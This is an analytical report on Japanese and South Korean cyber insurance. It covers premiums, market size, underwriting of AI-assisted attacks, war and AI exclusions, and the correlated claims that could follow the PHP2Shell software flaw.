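The General Insurance Association, which represents insurers, objects that small companies are the least able to pay compensation, so their customers would be left without protection. It thinks the regulator could solve its identification problem with better systems and procedures. Insurers would lose customers under the plan, but their objection is sound because compulsory liability insurance is most useful when the company responsible cannot pay. For example, a hypothetical online shop with annual revenue of ₩3 billion and data on 500,000 people would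 owe ₩5 billion if a tenth of them won ₩100,000 each.

The regulator is right, though, that a duty nobody enforces protects few people. But even full enforcement would not be enough to protect the invented shop's customers, because today's minimums would require the shop to hold at most ₩1 billion of cover for a ₩5 billion bill. A sensible compromise might be to keep small companies in the system, check the cover of those that already have to report a leak, and raise the lower minimums moderately. Insurers have paid out so little that they should be able to offer this without raising premiums much, unless payouts rise.

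They may rise, because the government is also trying to make compensation easier to get. Song told lawmakers that the regulator would strengthen statutory damages so that companies generally carry the burden of proof, 안세준 and 최효경 reported. Companies already have to disprove fault, so the change would matter most if they also had to disprove that a leak caused a later loss. More customers could then win, and claims would exhaust today's insurance limits much sooner.

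A separate plan from July 2026 would spare a company legal penalties if it compensated victims properly and took steps to prevent another leak, according to 이구순's *정부, 개인정보 유츨사고에 동의의결제 도입 추진* (2026). Fines can now reach 10% of revenue, so a company in SK Telecom's position would have a much stronger reason to settle. Its insurer might not share that reason, because it would pay part of the compensation but normally would not have paid the fine.

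Song also wants to use fines to finance a fund for victims. The fund's size and rules are still unclear, but it could pay people whose data leaked from a company that is bankrupt or never bought insurance. Raising the insurance minimum for the largest companies would not help these people.

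## Why South Korean premiums grew faster than the number of policies

South Korean companies spent much more on cyber insurance in 2026, but the number of policies grew only slightly. From January to September, five large insurers (Samsung Fire & Marine, Hyundai Marine & Fire, DB, Meritz and KB) collected ₩52.2 billion in direct premiums, up 40% from ₩37.3 billion a year earlier, according to 홍's *외형 커진 사이버 보험 '착시효과'* (2026). Their policies in force rose only 3.9%, from 6,302 to 6,546. Most of the increase in premiums came from cyber package policies, which companies buy voluntarily and cover far more than liability for leaks. Insurers collected nearly all of the increase before the October breaches.

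### Three ways the average premium can rise

Dividing premiums by policies in force gives the average for each period:

2025: ₩37.3 billion ÷ 6,302 ≈ ₩5.9 million

2026: ₩52.2 billion ÷ 6,546 ≈ ₩8.0 million

The average premium per policy rose by about 35%. Both averages cover nine months, so they can be compared with each other, but neither is the yearly price of a policy. At the old average, the 244 additional policies would have brought in about ₩1.4 billion, a tenth of the actual ₩14.9 billion increase in total premiums.

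Insurers may have charged more for the same cover. Customers may have bought higher limits or insured more kinds of loss. Sales may also have shifted toward more expensive products, which raises the average premium even if no existing customer pays more. For example, a hypothetical insurer might have 99 basic policies at ₩4 million each and one package policy at ₩150 million. Selling one more package policy would raise its premiums by 27% and its policy count by 1%.

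Premiums may have grown faster than the number of policies because insurers raised prices, in which case companies are no better protected than in 2025. If the cause was higher limits or package policies, some companies are better protected, though probably not many.

An industry source told 홍 that prices had probably risen because insurers had recently been paying out a larger share of their premiums in claims. The source thought purchases by large companies after well-known hacks had also contributed. A price increase would have to be unusually steep to explain a 35% rise on its own. 최현화 (2023), in *국내사이버보험 현황과과제*, a presentation for Samsung Fire & Marine, put the yearly increases in South Korean cyber rates at 11.0% in 2019, 12.1% in 2020, 25.4% in 2021 and 19.8% in 2022. The largest of these is well short of 35%, although the figures are too old to rule out a bigger jump in 2026.

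Customers who raise their limits can pay much more premium without buying another policy. SK Telecom had ₩3 billion of cover when hackers breached it in 2025, according to The Investor's *Hanwha, Samsung move to fill coverage gap as corporate breaches fuel demand*. Its limit is now ₩100 billion. The five insurers' totals may not include that policy, but a few increases this large could noticeably raise them. Because higher limits cost less per won of cover, insurers' maximum payout may have grown by more than 40%.

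### What package policies cover and who buys them

A package policy adds several of the company's own losses to the liability cover of the compulsory policies. 정 and 홍 between them list:

- liability for leaks of personal data and confidential information
- the cost of restoring data
- income lost while the business is interrupted
- the cost of extortion, including money paid to the hacker
- the cost of repairing the company's reputation
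- regulatory fines, as far as the policy wording and the law allow.

Some packages also pay for accidents. Chubb (2026), an international insurer that sells cyber cover in South Korea, pays to recover data lost through programming mistakes or human error. Its extortion cover pays for technical, legal and public relations advice as well as the ransom.

From January to September, package policies made up 255 (7%) of the five insurers' 3,642 new contracts but brought in about ₩38.3 billion (73.3%) of premiums. If all that money came from the 255 new contracts, packages averaged ₩150 million each and other policies about ₩4.1 million. The package average is probably too high, because some of the premium may belong to older contracts. 전자신문's editorial *정보보호, 보험 안전망도 중요하다* (2026) says the five insurers have only a few hundred package policies in force. Even if they had 900, the average would be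 about ₩43 million, still far above the price of a basic policy.

Figures for the first half of the year show the shift more clearly because they separate the products in both years. Package premiums rose 43.5%, from about ₩16.0 billion to ₩23.0 billion. This ₩7.0 billion increase exceeded the ₩6.6 billion increase in total cyber premiums because compulsory insurance premiums fell. The package share of premiums rose from 64.6% to 73.3%. If packages also had a 64.6% share from January to September 2025, they account for about 95% of the nine-month increase.

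Still, packages are only a partial explanation, because their premiums can rise through higher prices, higher limits or more customers, and the insurers' published totals don't separate these. 홍 concludes that purchases by some large companies drove the growth. That seems the best reading of the figures, with price increases playing a smaller part.

### Premiums rose before the October attacks

Subtracting the first-half figures, which 정 reports, from the nine-month figures gives the third quarter.

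| Period | Premiums, 2025 | Premiums, 2026 | Change | New contracts, 2025 | New contracts, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | ₩24.8 billion | ₩31.3 billion | +26% | 2,307 | 2,486 | +8% |
| July to September (implied) | ₩12.5 billion | ₩20.9 billion | +67% | 1,220 | 1,156 | −5% |
| January to September | ₩37.3 billion | ₩52.2 billion | +40% | 3,527 | 3,642 | +3% |

Premiums grew much faster in the third quarter even though insurers sold fewer new contracts than a year before. The October attacks can't explain this, because attackers began stealing data from South Korean banks only in late September. Even a company that reacted at once would hardly have had time to choose a policy, answer the insurer's questions and pay before the quarter ended.

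The large breaches of 2025 are a more likely cause, and companies may also have been preparing for the higher privacy fines that took effect on September 11. But the market is so small that 56 package policies at ₩150 million each would account for the whole third-quarter increase of ₩8.4 billion. A few large customers renewing in July instead of June could also have moved premiums into the third quarter without anybody buying more insurance.

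As of December 4, nobody appears to have published fourth-quarter sales figures. The five insurers collected about ₩15.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, so they would need about ₩25 billion in the same quarter of 2026 to match the third quarter's growth rate. A smaller total would be weak evidence that the October attacks increased sales, even if it were well above last year's.

At least one new product has appeared. *탐지에서 피해 보상까지...SK쉴더스, 중소기업 보안에 보험 연계* (전, 2026) reported on October 21 that the security company SK Shieldus was linking insurance to its service that detects and responds to attacks on small firms. The number of firms that have signed up is not public.

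### How large the market is

Published estimates of the whole South Korean market differ by a factor of more than 15. The table converts them at ₩1,400 to the dollar, the rate 전자신문 used in its editorial.

| Where the figure appears | What it measures | Amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 홍, October 2026 | Whole market, 2025 | about $3 million | $3 million |
| 정 | Five insurers, 2025 | ₩52.5 billion | $37.5 million |
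| 박진혁 | Whole market, experts' yearly estimate | ₩60–65 billion | $43–46 million |
| The Investor | Whole market, Munich Re's 2024 estimate | $50 million | $50 million |

The $3 million figure can't be right if it is meant to cover all the products in the insurers' figures, because five insurers alone collected more than 12 times as much that year. 홍 also puts South Korea's share of the world market at 0.004%, which would make the world market worth $75 billion. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, treated $50 million as 0.3% of the total, which implies a world market of about $17 billion. In April, The Korea Times (2026) reported a South Korean share of 0.02%. That share of Munich Re's total is about $3.3 million, so it may come from the same mistaken figure. A missing zero could explain the error, since $30 million is at least the right order of magnitude.

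The Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Corporate Cyber Insurance Policies Surpass 7,000 Amid Spate of Hacking Incidents* gives a higher figure for direct premiums in 2025, ₩80.1 billion (about $57 million), based on data obtained through a lawmaker's office. This figure may cover more insurers or more products. Hanwha General Insurance, for example, is not one of the five insurers, and its cyber revenue tripled between November 2024 and June 2025, according to The Investor.

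The experts' estimate of ₩60–65 billion is reasonable for a year like 2025 but probably too low for 2026. Even if the five insurers collect no more in the fourth quarter than they did a year earlier, their total for 2026 will be about ₩67 billion, not counting other insurers' sales.

The lawmaker's data also shows that contracts rose 42% in 2025, from 5,406 to 7,683, after staying between 5,000 and 6,000 since 2021. The slow growth of 2026 therefore followed a year of rapid growth. Some companies may have bought basic cover in 2025 and others may have moved to larger policies a year later, but no published figures track individual customers.

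South Korea's cyber insurance market is small by any plausible estimate. Using the ₩60–65 billion estimate, 전자신문 calculates that France's cyber premiums are about eight times South Korea's, and US premiums more than 200 times. Per person, the gaps are roughly sixfold and thirtyfold. If the ₩80.1 billion estimate is used instead, France still spends nearly five times as much per person.

### Why more companies don't buy

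In 2025 the Korean Fire Protection Association, an insurance industry body that works on risk management, surveyed 300 information security practitioners. Of these, 67.7% knew of cyber insurance but only 6.9% reported that their company had it, according to 홍's *일상화된 AI 해킹* (2026). Some may not have known about a policy their finance department had bought, so the true share of companies with cover could be higher.

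In a separate survey published in 2026, the association asked 110 specialists in cyber risk and insurance whether companies had enough cover for the risks they face, and 92 of them (83.6%) said no. Some of these specialists presumably work for insurers and would benefit from higher sales, and their opinions don't measure uninsured losses. SK Telecom's case supports their view, however. The Investor reported that replacing customers' SIM cards alone would cost the company an estimated ₩170 billion, and its old policy, at ₩3 billion, was less than 2% of that.

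Insurers and companies describe a cycle that keeps cover low. Hacking methods vary and change quickly, and insurers have few past cases from which to estimate how often attacks will succeed or what they will cost. Kim Su-bin of the Korea Insurance Research Institute told 정 that cyber insurance has fewer such cases than other kinds of insurance. One breach at a large customer could cost hundreds of billions of won. Insurers pass on part of this risk, mostly to foreign reinsurers, whose prices and conditions can restrict how much cover insurers can offer. Insurers keep limits low in response to these risks and restrictions.

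A company then has to pay a high premium for a policy that might cover only a small part of a serious loss, and many decide not to buy it. With fewer customers, insurers collect less of the claims data they need to offer higher limits with confidence. Companies also increasingly want cover for harm that is hard to express in money, which makes it difficult for insurers to price.

Limits were already low in 2022, when 45% of the contracts in 최현화's presentation had a limit of ₩1.5 billion or less and 90% had one of ₩30 billion or less. Only some global companies had ₩50 billion or more. Large multinationals in North America and Europe usually bought limits of $250 million to $600 million, which is at least ₩350 billion at today's exchange rate.

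This cycle describes large companies better than small ones, yet large companies are apparently buying more cover. SK Telecom's new limit is evidence that an insurer will provide substantial cover to a customer that can pay for it. A small firm may need only about ₩1 billion of cover, which insurers already offer, so low limits can't be its main reason for not buying it.

Cost is a better explanation for small firms. In a 2024 Korea Internet & Security Agency survey of 6,500 companies, only half had a budget for data security, and three-quarters of those spent less than ₩5 million, The Investor reported. A ₩5 million premium would more than double what those firms spend. Only 2.7% of the companies surveyed had cyber insurance. Applying is also a burden, because insurers may require a risk survey and a very long questionnaire, according to 최현화.

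Small firms may also have reasonably judged that a leak would cost them little. 전자신문 blames light penalties and small damages awards for companies' habit of treating insurance as an unnecessary expense. The new privacy fines could change that judgment, but mainly for companies that expect the regulator to pursue them.

이윤애's *"해킹 땐 얼마 잃나"* (2026) reports a proposal to start by estimating each company's expected financial loss. A manager could then compare the premium with a specific amount instead of a general warning about hackers. This might persuade some companies to buy insurance, though an honest estimate could also convince others that they don't need it. The estimates would depend on the same scarce claims data that makes pricing difficult.

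Other proposals would lower the cost of insurance or add services to it. Kwon Soon-il, also of the Korea Insurance Research Institute, suggested tax benefits and premium subsidies in comments to The Investor. Jung Kwang-min of POSTECH wants the government to relax capital rules so that insurers can sell security management along with cover, 홍 reported in October. Relaxing them would need care, because insurers that face large, unpredictable claims need more capital than most.

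In May 2025, Samsung Fire & Marine launched a simpler policy for small firms, those with revenue below ₩100 billion and data on fewer than 3 million people. The five insurers' new contracts rose only 3.3% in the first nine months of 2026, so the policy has not yet produced a visible increase in buyers. Group insurance, in which many firms join one policy, might further reduce the cost and paperwork. Kwak Hoon, who leads new business strategy at the Korean Fire Protection Association, said on November 17 that the association was discussing this with major insurers and small firms and hoped for government support.

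## How insurers assess, price and limit AI-assisted attacks

Insurers price a cyber policy based on a company's size, industry and security, and on past claims by similar companies. AI-assisted attacks make those past claims less useful for predicting future ones. Insurers in Japan are responding by tightening terms and checking customers more closely, and those in South Korea are discussing similar checks. There is little public evidence on how well such checks predict claims.

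### From questionnaire to contract

Underwriting usually starts with a questionnaire about the company's sales, the data it holds, its past incidents and defenses such as multi-factor authentication and backups. The insurer may then scan the company's internet-facing systems, much as an attacker would, for old software or exposed login pages. A security certificate can replace some of the questions, because an auditor has already checked how the company manages security. The insurer uses this information to estimate how often such a company will have a claim and what an average claim will cost. It then sets the price, the payout limit and the exclusions (losses it won't cover).

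Small firms go through a shorter assessment. Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance, part of the MS&AD group, sells a one-year policy to members of Japan's chambers of commerce. In its 2025 brochure, the insurer asks for the latest annual sales and any incidents, or situations likely to lead to one, in the past three years. It discounts the price by up to 60% based on a checklist, presumably about security. The table shows the brochure's sample prices for companies with sales of ¥1 billion, limits of ¥100 million each for liability and response costs, and the full discounts.

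| Business | Yearly premium, broader plan | With cover for IT work done for clients |
|---|---|---|
| Food manufacturer | ¥83,390 | ¥148,800 |
| Supermarket | ¥179,650 | ¥223,590 |
| Software contractor | ¥250,240 | ¥1,446,550 |
| Hospital | ¥316,560 | ¥1,103,950 |

A hospital pays nearly four times as much as a food manufacturer for the same limits. The checklist can change the price by a factor of at most 2.5, so a company's industry can affect the price more than its security does. Cover for IT work, which pays when a company's work disrupts its clients' business, makes the software contractor's policy almost six times as expensive. The IDC Frontier outage, which interrupted services for 495 clients, shows why an insurer would charge so much for this cover.

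The broader plan also covers part of the cost of preventing a similar incident, although companies usually pay for their own security improvements.

### What a doubled frequency does to the price

In its simplest form, the price of a policy is:

premium = (expected claims per year × average cost of a claim) + expenses + margin for uncertainty

Suppose an insurer expects 2% of companies of a certain kind to make a claim each year. Nine claims in ten cost it ¥20 million each and the tenth costs ¥320 million, for an average of ¥50 million. Expected claims are then ¥1 million per policy a year. With ¥400,000 for expenses and a ¥300,000 margin, the annual premium is ¥1.7 million.

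| Invented case | Expected claims | Expenses | Margin | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual frequency (2%) | ¥1 million | ¥0.4 million | ¥0.3 million | ¥1.7 million |
| Frequency doubles to 4% | ¥2 million | ¥0.4 million | ¥0.3 million | ¥2.7 million |
| Frequency and margin both double | ¥2 million | ¥0.4 million | ¥0.6 million | ¥3 million |
| Frequency doubles, but the insurer caps payouts at ¥100 million | ¥1.12 million | ¥0.4 million | ¥0.3 million | ¥1.82 million |

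Doubling the frequency raises the premium by only 59%, because expenses and the margin stay the same. (In practice the rise would be somewhat larger, since sales commissions are usually a percentage of the premium.) If the insurer also becomes less sure of its estimate and doubles the margin, the increase is 76%.

In the last case, frequency doubles but the insurer raises its price by only 7%, because it pays at most ¥100 million for the rare large claim and leaves the customer to cover the other ¥220 million. A customer who looks only at the premium would hardly notice the reduction in cover. Average prices may therefore understate how much insurers have tightened cover.

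### Why past claims are a weaker guide

AI most directly upsets the estimate of claim frequency. If it lets people with little skill attack companies, last year's claims reflect a smaller group of attackers than companies face now. The effect on the average cost of a claim is harder to predict. AI might mainly add attacks on small targets that were not worth a skilled attacker's time. In the example, if frequency doubled and the average claim were ¥30 million, the premium would rise only to ¥1.9 million. But AI might also help attackers copy more data before anyone notices, and then both frequency and average cost would rise.

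Costs also take a long time to become known. Masakatsu Morii, an emeritus professor at Kobe University, told INTERNET Watch that harm from leaked personal data continues for years. An insurer that sets prices in December 2026 therefore knows roughly how many notifications there were in October but not what they will cost.

South Korean insurers also have few past cases to work from. They made 25 payments under compulsory personal-data policies from 2022 to July 2026. Even if hacking had not changed in that time, 25 payments would be consistent with an underlying average of anywhere from about 16 to 37 over the same period. The upper figure is more than twice the lower one, so an insurer relying on these payments could badly misjudge how often it will have to pay, even before considering the effect of AI.

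損保総研 (2025), a Japanese insurance research institute, had already listed AI, war risk and the measurement of cyber risk among the industry's unsolved problems in February 2025, before the autumn 2026 attacks.

Morii thinks AI is not the only cause of the recent leaks, and doubts that it is a major threat to a company that deals properly with its vulnerabilities. Pain and Romanosky likewise found that many incidents still come from preventable weaknesses such as weak passwords, missing patches and badly configured systems. If they are right, insurers can still use their old questions to tell good risks from bad ones, even if the overall level of claims has changed. PHP2Shell is a partial exception, though a company that knew which of its servers ran PHP could still react faster than one that did not.

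### Tighter terms and a new scanning service

Yoshinari Endo of Tokio Marine said in November that the insurer may cap payouts or tighten terms depending on a customer's risk profile, Claims Journal reported. Endo did not give a threshold or say how many customers this might affect. Neither Tokio Marine nor Sompo appears to have announced a general price increase by early December. Cyber policies commonly run for a year, and insurers normally have to wait until renewal to change the terms, so a company that bought cover in September 2026 may keep the same terms until September 2027.

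Sompo is trying to learn more about its customers and prevent some of their claims. Its main insurance company, its risk management company and Trend Micro's TrendAI were due to launch a service called SOMPO Cyber Risk Scan on December 1, according to クラウド Watch's *損保ジャパン・SOMPOリスク・TrendAIが連携、損保ジャパンのサイバー保険契約者にASMを提供* (2026). The service continuously scans policyholders' internet-facing systems. Customers can check the results at any time on a dashboard that suggests how to fix each problem, and can take questions to a support desk, according to FinWave Japan.

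Continuous scanning suits fast-changing attacks better than a yearly questionnaire does. A scan could find a server put online by mistake within days, while a questionnaire would miss it until renewal at best. Scans can also find systems that a company has forgotten and so wouldn't report on a form.

But the service covers only companies that agree to it, and careless companies may be less likely to agree. An outside scan also can't show whether staff fall for phishing emails or whether backups work, and it may miss weaknesses at contractors. 三村 reported that about 60,000 of Sompo's own customer records may have leaked through Scala, which handled inquiries about one of Sompo's services. A scan of Sompo's systems would probably not have found the weakness.

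Sompo and its partners have not publicly linked the results to prices. It is unclear what happens if a customer ignores a warning about a weakness and is then breached through it. Customers would be wise to ask before they consent, because the dashboard would leave a record showing that they could have known about the weakness.

### Pricing by certificate

Kwak Hoon of the Korean Fire Protection Association told a seminar on November 17 that South Korean insurers have no direct way to link a company's premium rate to its security. Hong reported that Kwak proposed reworking ISMS-P, a state-recognized certificate for managing information security and personal data, for use in underwriting. Kwak considers the existing alternatives weak because global insurers' questionnaires and outside firms' ratings can be subjective or miss a company's internal structure.

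The certificate would need reworking because a company either has it or does not, and insurers need finer distinctions to set a price. An insurer would want to know, for example, how quickly a company patches and whether an intruder could delete its backups. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana all held security certificates when attackers got in. Certified companies may still have fewer breaches than others, but these three cases don't support a large discount for certification.

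The bigger obstacle is that only about 1,500 South Korean companies have ISMS-P certification. The five large insurers had 6,546 policies in force at the end of September, so even if every certified company held one, those companies would account for less than a quarter of the policies. The rest would include most small firms, which insurers already know least about. Kwak acknowledges this and wants the government to support risk assessments and insurance for suppliers and small firms.

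An undated leaflet from BSI-J, the Japanese arm of a British certification company, advertised a 60% discount from Sompo's main insurance company for companies that BSI-J had certified to ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard. These companies also had less paperwork to complete for a quote. Assuming the insurer's expenses and margin shrink in proportion to the price, a 60% discount is justified only if certified companies cost it 60% less in claims. The insurer may also have set the full price high with the discount in mind.

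Discounts could encourage better security if executives pay attention to them. *Recovery And Insurability* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in a PwC survey of 71 countries, 42% of chief executives and board members put insurance premiums and insurability among their five best measures of whether a cyber strategy works. Security leaders ranked it eighth out of ten measures.

### Do the checks predict claims?

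No public data from Japan or South Korea appears to show that companies with good scan results or certificates make fewer claims. Neither Mitsui Sumitomo's brochure nor BSI-J's leaflet gives claims figures to justify a 60% discount. The insurers may have such figures and keep them private, since good pricing data is valuable to competitors.

A proper test would record each company's score first, wait, and then compare claims among companies of similar size and industry. It would need many companies. Suppose 1,000 certified companies have 10 claims in a year and 1,000 uncertified ones have 20. With so few claims, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. South Korea has only 1,500 certified companies, and many of them may have no insurance, so a convincing answer could take years, and attackers may have changed their methods again by then.

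Even a clear difference would leave the cause uncertain, because companies that seek a certificate or agree to a scan probably care more about security in the first place. This hardly matters for pricing, since an insurer only needs to know who will claim less. But Sompo also hopes to prevent attacks, and for that the scan itself must change what companies do.

The indirect evidence is better, because many breaches come from weaknesses that an outside scan can find, such as exposed servers with missing patches. Insurers can reasonably expect scans to predict some claims, but this evidence doesn't justify any particular discount.

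### Specialists join large groups

Two of Europe's largest insurance groups have decided to rely on specialists that combine insurance with continuous monitoring. In May, Allianz Commercial (2026) announced that it would hand its standalone commercial cyber business to Coalition, an American specialist with more than 100,000 policyholders. Coalition will be mainly responsible for pricing, products, prevention and claims, while Allianz will provide its sales network and the financial backing for the policies. The partnership will last at least ten years and still needed regulatory approval when the companies announced it.

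In August, Munich Re (2026) agreed to buy At-Bay, which insures small and medium-sized American companies and monitors their security throughout the policy. The deal values At-Bay at $575 million, about twice the $278 million in premiums it wrote in 2025. Those premiums were nearly five times the highest estimate of South Korea's entire cyber insurance market. Munich Re expects to complete the purchase in the first quarter of 2027.

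Large insurers probably make these deals mainly for the data. A specialist that scans tens of thousands of companies and also handles their claims can check which weaknesses led to losses, a comparison missing in Japan and South Korea. Allianz Commercial says Coalition's approach results in fewer claims but gives no figures. The deals are better evidence that large insurers believe in this model than that it works.

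Allianz's payment will depend partly on the growth and profitability of the business. The two can conflict, because the easiest way for an insurer to grow is to charge too little, and the resulting losses may take years to appear.

The first phase of the Allianz deal covers countries such as the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and At-Bay's customers are American, so neither deal does much for Japanese or South Korean companies yet. Kim Su-bin of the Korea Insurance Research Institute told 정 that a South Korean version could emerge in which security companies provide the technology and insurers provide the capital, but that insurers must first build up their own cyber expertise. Insurers there have so few local claims that they might do well to buy foreign data too, since attackers use the same tools across borders, although damages awards and common software differ.

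### Exclusions for state-backed attacks

An insurer can also limit its risk by excluding certain attacks, and war is the oldest such exclusion. Japanese non-life insurance customarily excludes war losses because they can be enormous, and cyber insurance does the same (黒田, 2024).

The insurance market Lloyd's of London goes further by requiring cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks as well as war, and an insurer can comply by using any of four model clauses, according to Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions*. The Lloyd's Market Association published the first versions in December 2021 and has since revised them. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) compares the four clauses, which differ greatly for a company that a foreign state spies on in peacetime.

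| Model clause | State attack without major national harm | State attack that seriously harms a country's essential services |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | No cover | No cover |
| No. 2 | Cover up to special, lower limits | No cover |
| No. 3 | Cover up to the normal limit | No cover |
| No. 4 | Cover up to the normal limit | No cover, except for affected systems outside the harmed country |

Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* has blanks where the insurer fills in the lower limits. If the insurer leaves them empty, the customer has no cover for any state attack. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* is the strictest of the four because it applies even when an attack causes no national harm.

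It would be hard to apply any of these exclusions to a lone thief. The January 2023 wording of *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* counts an attack as a cyber operation only if a state carried it out, ordered it or controlled it. The attacker whom CrowdStrike traced in South Korea probably speaks Chinese, used a Chinese-developed tool and wanted money. None of this shows that a government ordered the attack. An insurer using No. 4 would also have to show a "major detrimental impact" on the country's security or its essential services. Financial institutions count as essential services, but stealing customer data does not by itself stop a bank from working.

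The espionage group that CrowdStrike found using ARTEX is a harder case. If an insurer could prove that the group worked for a state, the group's victims might have no cover under No. 1 but full cover under No. 3. Finding ARTEX on a server doesn't determine who pays, because the tool would be the same in every case.

Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) notes that an insurer must prove both that an exclusion applies and that the state's actions caused the loss. Under No. 4, the insurer and the policyholder consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which may include a formal accusation by the government of the country where the affected system is. If that government makes no accusation, Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) lets the insurer reasonably infer who was responsible, but the insurer must still prove its case with other evidence.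 Clifford Chance expects attribution to cause more disputes than anything else in these clauses. A security firm's judgment of "moderate confidence" might be enough to guide a bank's defenses but too weak to justify denying the bank's claim.

Even when an attack can be attributed to a state, an insurer may be unable to rely on an old war exclusion. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US and UK governments blamed on Russia. A New Jersey court refused to let its insurers rely on a war exclusion in a property policy, according to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by the law firm Kennedys, explains that the insurers lost because the attack was not traditional warfare, rather than because they could not show who was behind it. Kennedys thinks the court was wrong. Newer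 clauses avoid the problem by treating state cyber operations separately from physical war.

While it is unclear who carried out an attack, an insurer may pay for investigators and other urgent help but reserve the right to refuse the claim later, according to Simmons & Simmons. The breached company gets help quickly but may not know for months whether the attack is covered.

Japanese and South Korean policies may not use the Lloyd's wording, so companies have to check their own. The Lloyd's clauses can still affect these companies through foreign reinsurance. If a reinsurer excludes a state attack that the local policy covers, the local insurer has to pay the whole claim itself, which gives it a reason to copy the exclusion.

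### Exclusions for AI

Some insurers, mainly in the US, have begun to exclude AI from policies other than cyber insurance. Recamara (2026) reports in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that standard forms excluding generative AI from general liability insurance, which covers things like injuries to customers, have been available in the US since January. Policies that don't mention AI, including cyber policies, could also lead to disputed claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

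John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned on October 15 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty," and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Much of this debate concerns companies' own AI agents, which may misuse the access they have been given. An insurer could plausibly exclude that risk or charge separately for it, because a company knows which agents it runs.

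Excluding attacks in which the criminal used AI would be far less practical. Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's risk business, said it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss when it merely develops an existing risk. An insurer would have to prove that the attackers used AI, and for many of the autumn's breaches nobody has established whether they did. If almost every attacker now uses AI for something, the exclusion would also remove most of the cover the customer is paying for. Brokers like Marsh earn money by selling insurance and have an interest in broad cover, but Studer's argument does not depend on that.

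As of early December, there was no public report of an insurer refusing a claim from the autumn's attacks in Japan or South Korea because a state was behind the attack or because the attacker used AI. Many claims were only weeks old, and insurers and customers often settle disputes privately, so an insurer could still refuse a claim on these grounds or may already have done so without it being reported.

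## When one software flaw can cause many claims

An insurer can price every customer correctly and still lose heavily if many of them claim in the same year. In most kinds of insurance, distance limits this danger. No single earthquake will damage buildings in both Japan and California, so an insurer can safely cover both, according to the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Managing Cyber Insurance Accumulation Risk* (2020). But companies in both places may run the same software, so one flaw could lead to claims from both.

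### How correlation changes the arithmetic

Take an insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 2% chance per year of a ¥100 million claim. (These inputs and the correlations below are invented.) The expected loss is:

1,000 × 2% × ¥100 million = ¥2 billion

Actual losses vary around that average, and the standard deviation measures by how much. For *n* policies, each with a chance *p* of a claim of size *L*, it is:

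standard deviation = *L* × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*])

Here *ρ* is the correlation between any two policies. It is 0 if a claim by one company doesn't change the other's chance of claiming, and 1 if the two always claim in the same years. The expected loss is ¥2 billion in either case below, but the standard deviation rises from about ¥0.44 billion (¥100 million × √19.6) with no correlation to about ¥3.2 billion with a correlation of only 0.05.

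Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. The percentages in the table compare each standard deviation with the expected loss.

| Policies | Expected loss | Standard deviation, independent claims | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ¥2 billion | ¥0.44 billion (22%) | ¥3.2 billion (158%) |
| 10,000 | ¥20 billion | ¥1.4 billion (7%) | ¥31 billion (157%) |

Even a correlation of 0.05 can leave an insurer exposed to very large losses. In one pattern that produces this correlation, about 16 of the 1,000 companies claim in 49 years out of 50, and the insurer pays ¥1.6 billion each year. In the remaining year, a shared flaw leads to about 239 claims, which cost ¥24 billion. The insurer has an 82% chance of avoiding such a year in any given decade. If it does, its losses for that decade would be more than 20% below the long-run average, which might tempt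 it to cut prices.

Because bad years are rare, insurers can't measure the correlation between claims from their own records and have to estimate it from scenarios. For example, the insurer Beazley spent a year working with Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re to model the losses from a major malware attack.

### PHP2Shell from first attempts to break-ins

PHP2Shell had many of the features that insurers fear in a software flaw. Programmers use PHP to write the part of a website that runs on the server. Roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known use it, according to Hinton (2026) in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*. The two flaws let an attacker run code on a server, or read passwords and other secrets from its memory, without logging in.

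The flaws also affected more than websites. CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models to insurers, links more than 600 technologies to PHP. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) reports CyberCube's warning that customers often can't fix the PHP in these products themselves and may not know it is there.

Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before patches came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). After the patches, the attempts ran into the millions. Baptista and colleagues reported that organizations from Tokyo to Helsinki took banking, airline, rail, tax and government services offline.

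The patches did not protect everybody. On October 22, Palo Alto Networks still had no fix for any version of its firewall software, and its competitors Fortinet and Cisco were still checking their products, according to *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (Zorz, 2026). The next day, PHP's developers disclosed a third flaw, still unfixed on November 4, that can affect even fully patched servers with an unusual setup.

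CyberCube knew of no confirmed break-ins as of October 23. On October 26, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaws. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that the attackers had taken over 24 firewalls by October 28 in a campaign against targets in four countries. *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) attributes the attacks to hackers linked to China and reports that two of the firewalls belonged to an organization affiliated with the US government.

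More than 22.6 million systems reachable from the internet were potentially vulnerable on October 30, according to *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026). But attackers had failed to take over any site that runs on WordPress, a popular program for building websites.

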